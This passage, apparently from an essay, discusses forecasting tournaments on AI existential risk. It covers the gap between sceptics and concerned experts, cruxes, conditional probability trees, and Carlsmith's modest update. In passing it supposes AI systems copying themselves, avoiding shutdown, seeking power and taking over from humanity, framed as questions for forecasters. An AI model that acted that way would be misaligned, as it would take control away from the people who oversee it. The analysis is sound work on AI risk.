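The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly. This made any persuasion easy to see, but it also means the gap is weak evidence of how far apart superforecasters and AI specialists usually are.

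Dividing the question did show where the two groups disagreed. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Almost all of the gap in their estimates of catastrophe therefore came from what they expected such AI to do, and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Good Judgment's superforecasters had likewise diverged from Carlsmith on what would happen after the dangerous systems existed.

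The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The agreement is hard to interpret because this question covered both a longer period and milder outcomes. If the sceptics' 30% came from a constant yearly risk, the risk by 2100 would be about 2.7%, over 20 times their estimate of existential catastrophe. The rest of the difference must come from the milder outcomes, or from the sceptics expecting the danger to arrive later.

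### Questions that might change people's minds

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration like this would change their estimates. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one.

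Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Probability theory limits how much better any question could do, because if both groups expected a question to bring them together, they would already be closer. Under the rule Carlsmith used to check his own estimate, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% can see at most a 1.2% chance of ever raising it to 10%.

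The groups also wanted different evidence, so an answer that settled one group's doubts would often leave the other unmoved. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. One crux that worked well for both groups was whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that some participants relied on people they trusted as well as on the steps of an argument.

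The concerned group also gave multi-step arguments more weight than the sceptics did, who doubted that such arguments help anyone predict the future. One reader thought this difference might come from the debate itself rather than from temperament, because someone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them.

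A third reader noticed that the concerned group began its summary of its own position with the claim that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' summary of that position omitted the claim. If the sceptics had missed it, they may have spent eight weeks judging a chain of events leading to disaster without seriously considering the one leading to survival.

The Institute's conditional trees address part of this problem. A chain covers only the branch on which every step happens, while a tree also includes the branches on which some steps fail, and forecasters estimate the risk on each. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that testers find an AI that can avoid shutdown by 2030, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if they do and 5% if they don't. The overall risk is 20% × 30% + 80% × 5%, or 10%. Further questions can divide each branch again.

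This would have helped with the cruxes, which are probably related. For example, if testers find AI systems seeking power, it is also more likely that AI can write and deploy new AI systems. The Institute did not know how closely such answers were linked, so it could not tell how people would react to learning several at once. In a tree, forecasters estimate the second answer separately for each possible answer to the first. The project uses AI experts' forecasts to build a tree that is as informative as possible about AI risk. Finding informative questions is a more modest aim than producing agreement, because two people can accept the same tree and assign very different probabilities to every branch.

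### What short-run accuracy can show

Before the persuasion tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risks, because feedback is slow and nobody has found good short-term substitutes for long-run outcomes. This makes it harder to use results to decide whom to trust when argument does not bring people together.

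Accuracy on the tournament's first questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, and superforecasters and experts both greatly underestimated AI's chances at the Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million, while one estimate for GPT-4 alone was about $60 million. A forum commenter who discussed these figures cautioned that pessimistic forecasts about progress tend to fail first. A prediction that a milestone won't be reached by 2030 fails as soon as the milestone is reached, while the opposite prediction can't be proved wrong until 2030.

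Other forecasts have missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people underestimated scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, but overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, predicting 88% when it was 81%. Some had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores for fear of scrutiny. In effect, they added a step to the forecast, that a company would publish the result, and gave it too low a probability. This is a small example of the error Yudkowsky describes, on a question that could be checked within a year.

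In February 2026 the Institute published the fifth round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. According to the summary, AI systems were expected to overtake the best human forecasters within a few years, although people disagreed about how much that would matter. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the full report differed greatly from the summary. Good Judgment has a stake in how people rate superforecasters against machines.

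AI seems to have caught up with superforecasters quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters in May on questions generated from data such as share prices and economic statistics. One system has since overtaken superforecasters on questions from forecasting platforms, which more often concern novel, one-off events. But even these questions are resolved soon enough to score. If an AI system did well on them and put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 1%, we would have the same problem as with a superforecaster who did both.

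Results about AI progress mainly test Carlsmith's first premise, on which the superforecasters were already more confident than he was. Raising their estimate for that premise from 80% to 100% would increase the product of their medians by only a quarter. They disagree with him almost entirely about the last three premises. Neither the tournament's scores nor the expert panel can test whether a $1 trillion disaster would grow into a permanent loss of power, because no such disaster has happened yet.

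The scores may still provide indirect evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived. If AI keeps advancing faster than the sceptics expect, that is evidence against their assumption and therefore some evidence against their estimates for the later steps. Most of the collaboration's questions will have answers in 2030, but the Institute leaves open how much to trust the more accurate group's forecasts for 2100.

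Forecasts that nobody can score may still be useful, because a record of probabilities shows how opinion changes and gives people in policy debates something definite to disagree about. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger compares such forecasts to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have conducted since the 1960s. The comparison fits only partly, because economists soon learn the actual inflation rate.

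### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Superforecasters' low estimates are awkward for anyone who thinks the risk is high. Scott Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at about 33%, and in *The Extinction Tournament* he asked whether he should lower it because of the persuasion tournament's results. Carlsmith faced the same question about Good Judgment's survey, and he says he moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters.

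Carlsmith had read the superforecasters' written arguments and found few that changed his mind. Without persuasive arguments, he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does. He saw the last premise, to which the superforecasters gave 40% and he had given 95%, as largely a question of ethics. Someone who thinks a future run by AI could be good may expect exactly the same events as Carlsmith and still give the premise a low probability. But replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so this disagreement can explain only a small part of the gap.

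His first reason is weaker than it looks, as he partly recognised. Much of a good forecaster's skill may lie in how they weigh each consideration, which written explanations rarely convey. Superforecasters might be right for reasons they cannot state, just as experienced nurses could recognise an infection before they could say how. But the nurses had seen many infected babies, whereas superforecasters have no experience of what happens after AI does a trillion dollars of damage.

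Carlsmith also accepted that he couldn't ignore the results. If high numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, low ones had to make him less worried, and by an amount that depended on what he had expected. Suppose he had put the risk at 10%, and thought there was a 75% chance that the superforecasters would come out lower than he did. If a higher answer would have raised his estimate to 16%, a lower one should have reduced it to 8%, because

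75% × 8% + 25% × 16% = 10%.

Carlsmith thinks he would have expected the superforecasters to give lower estimates, which justifies only a modest change. But he did not write down a forecast of their answers in advance, so he could not calculate how large the change should have been.
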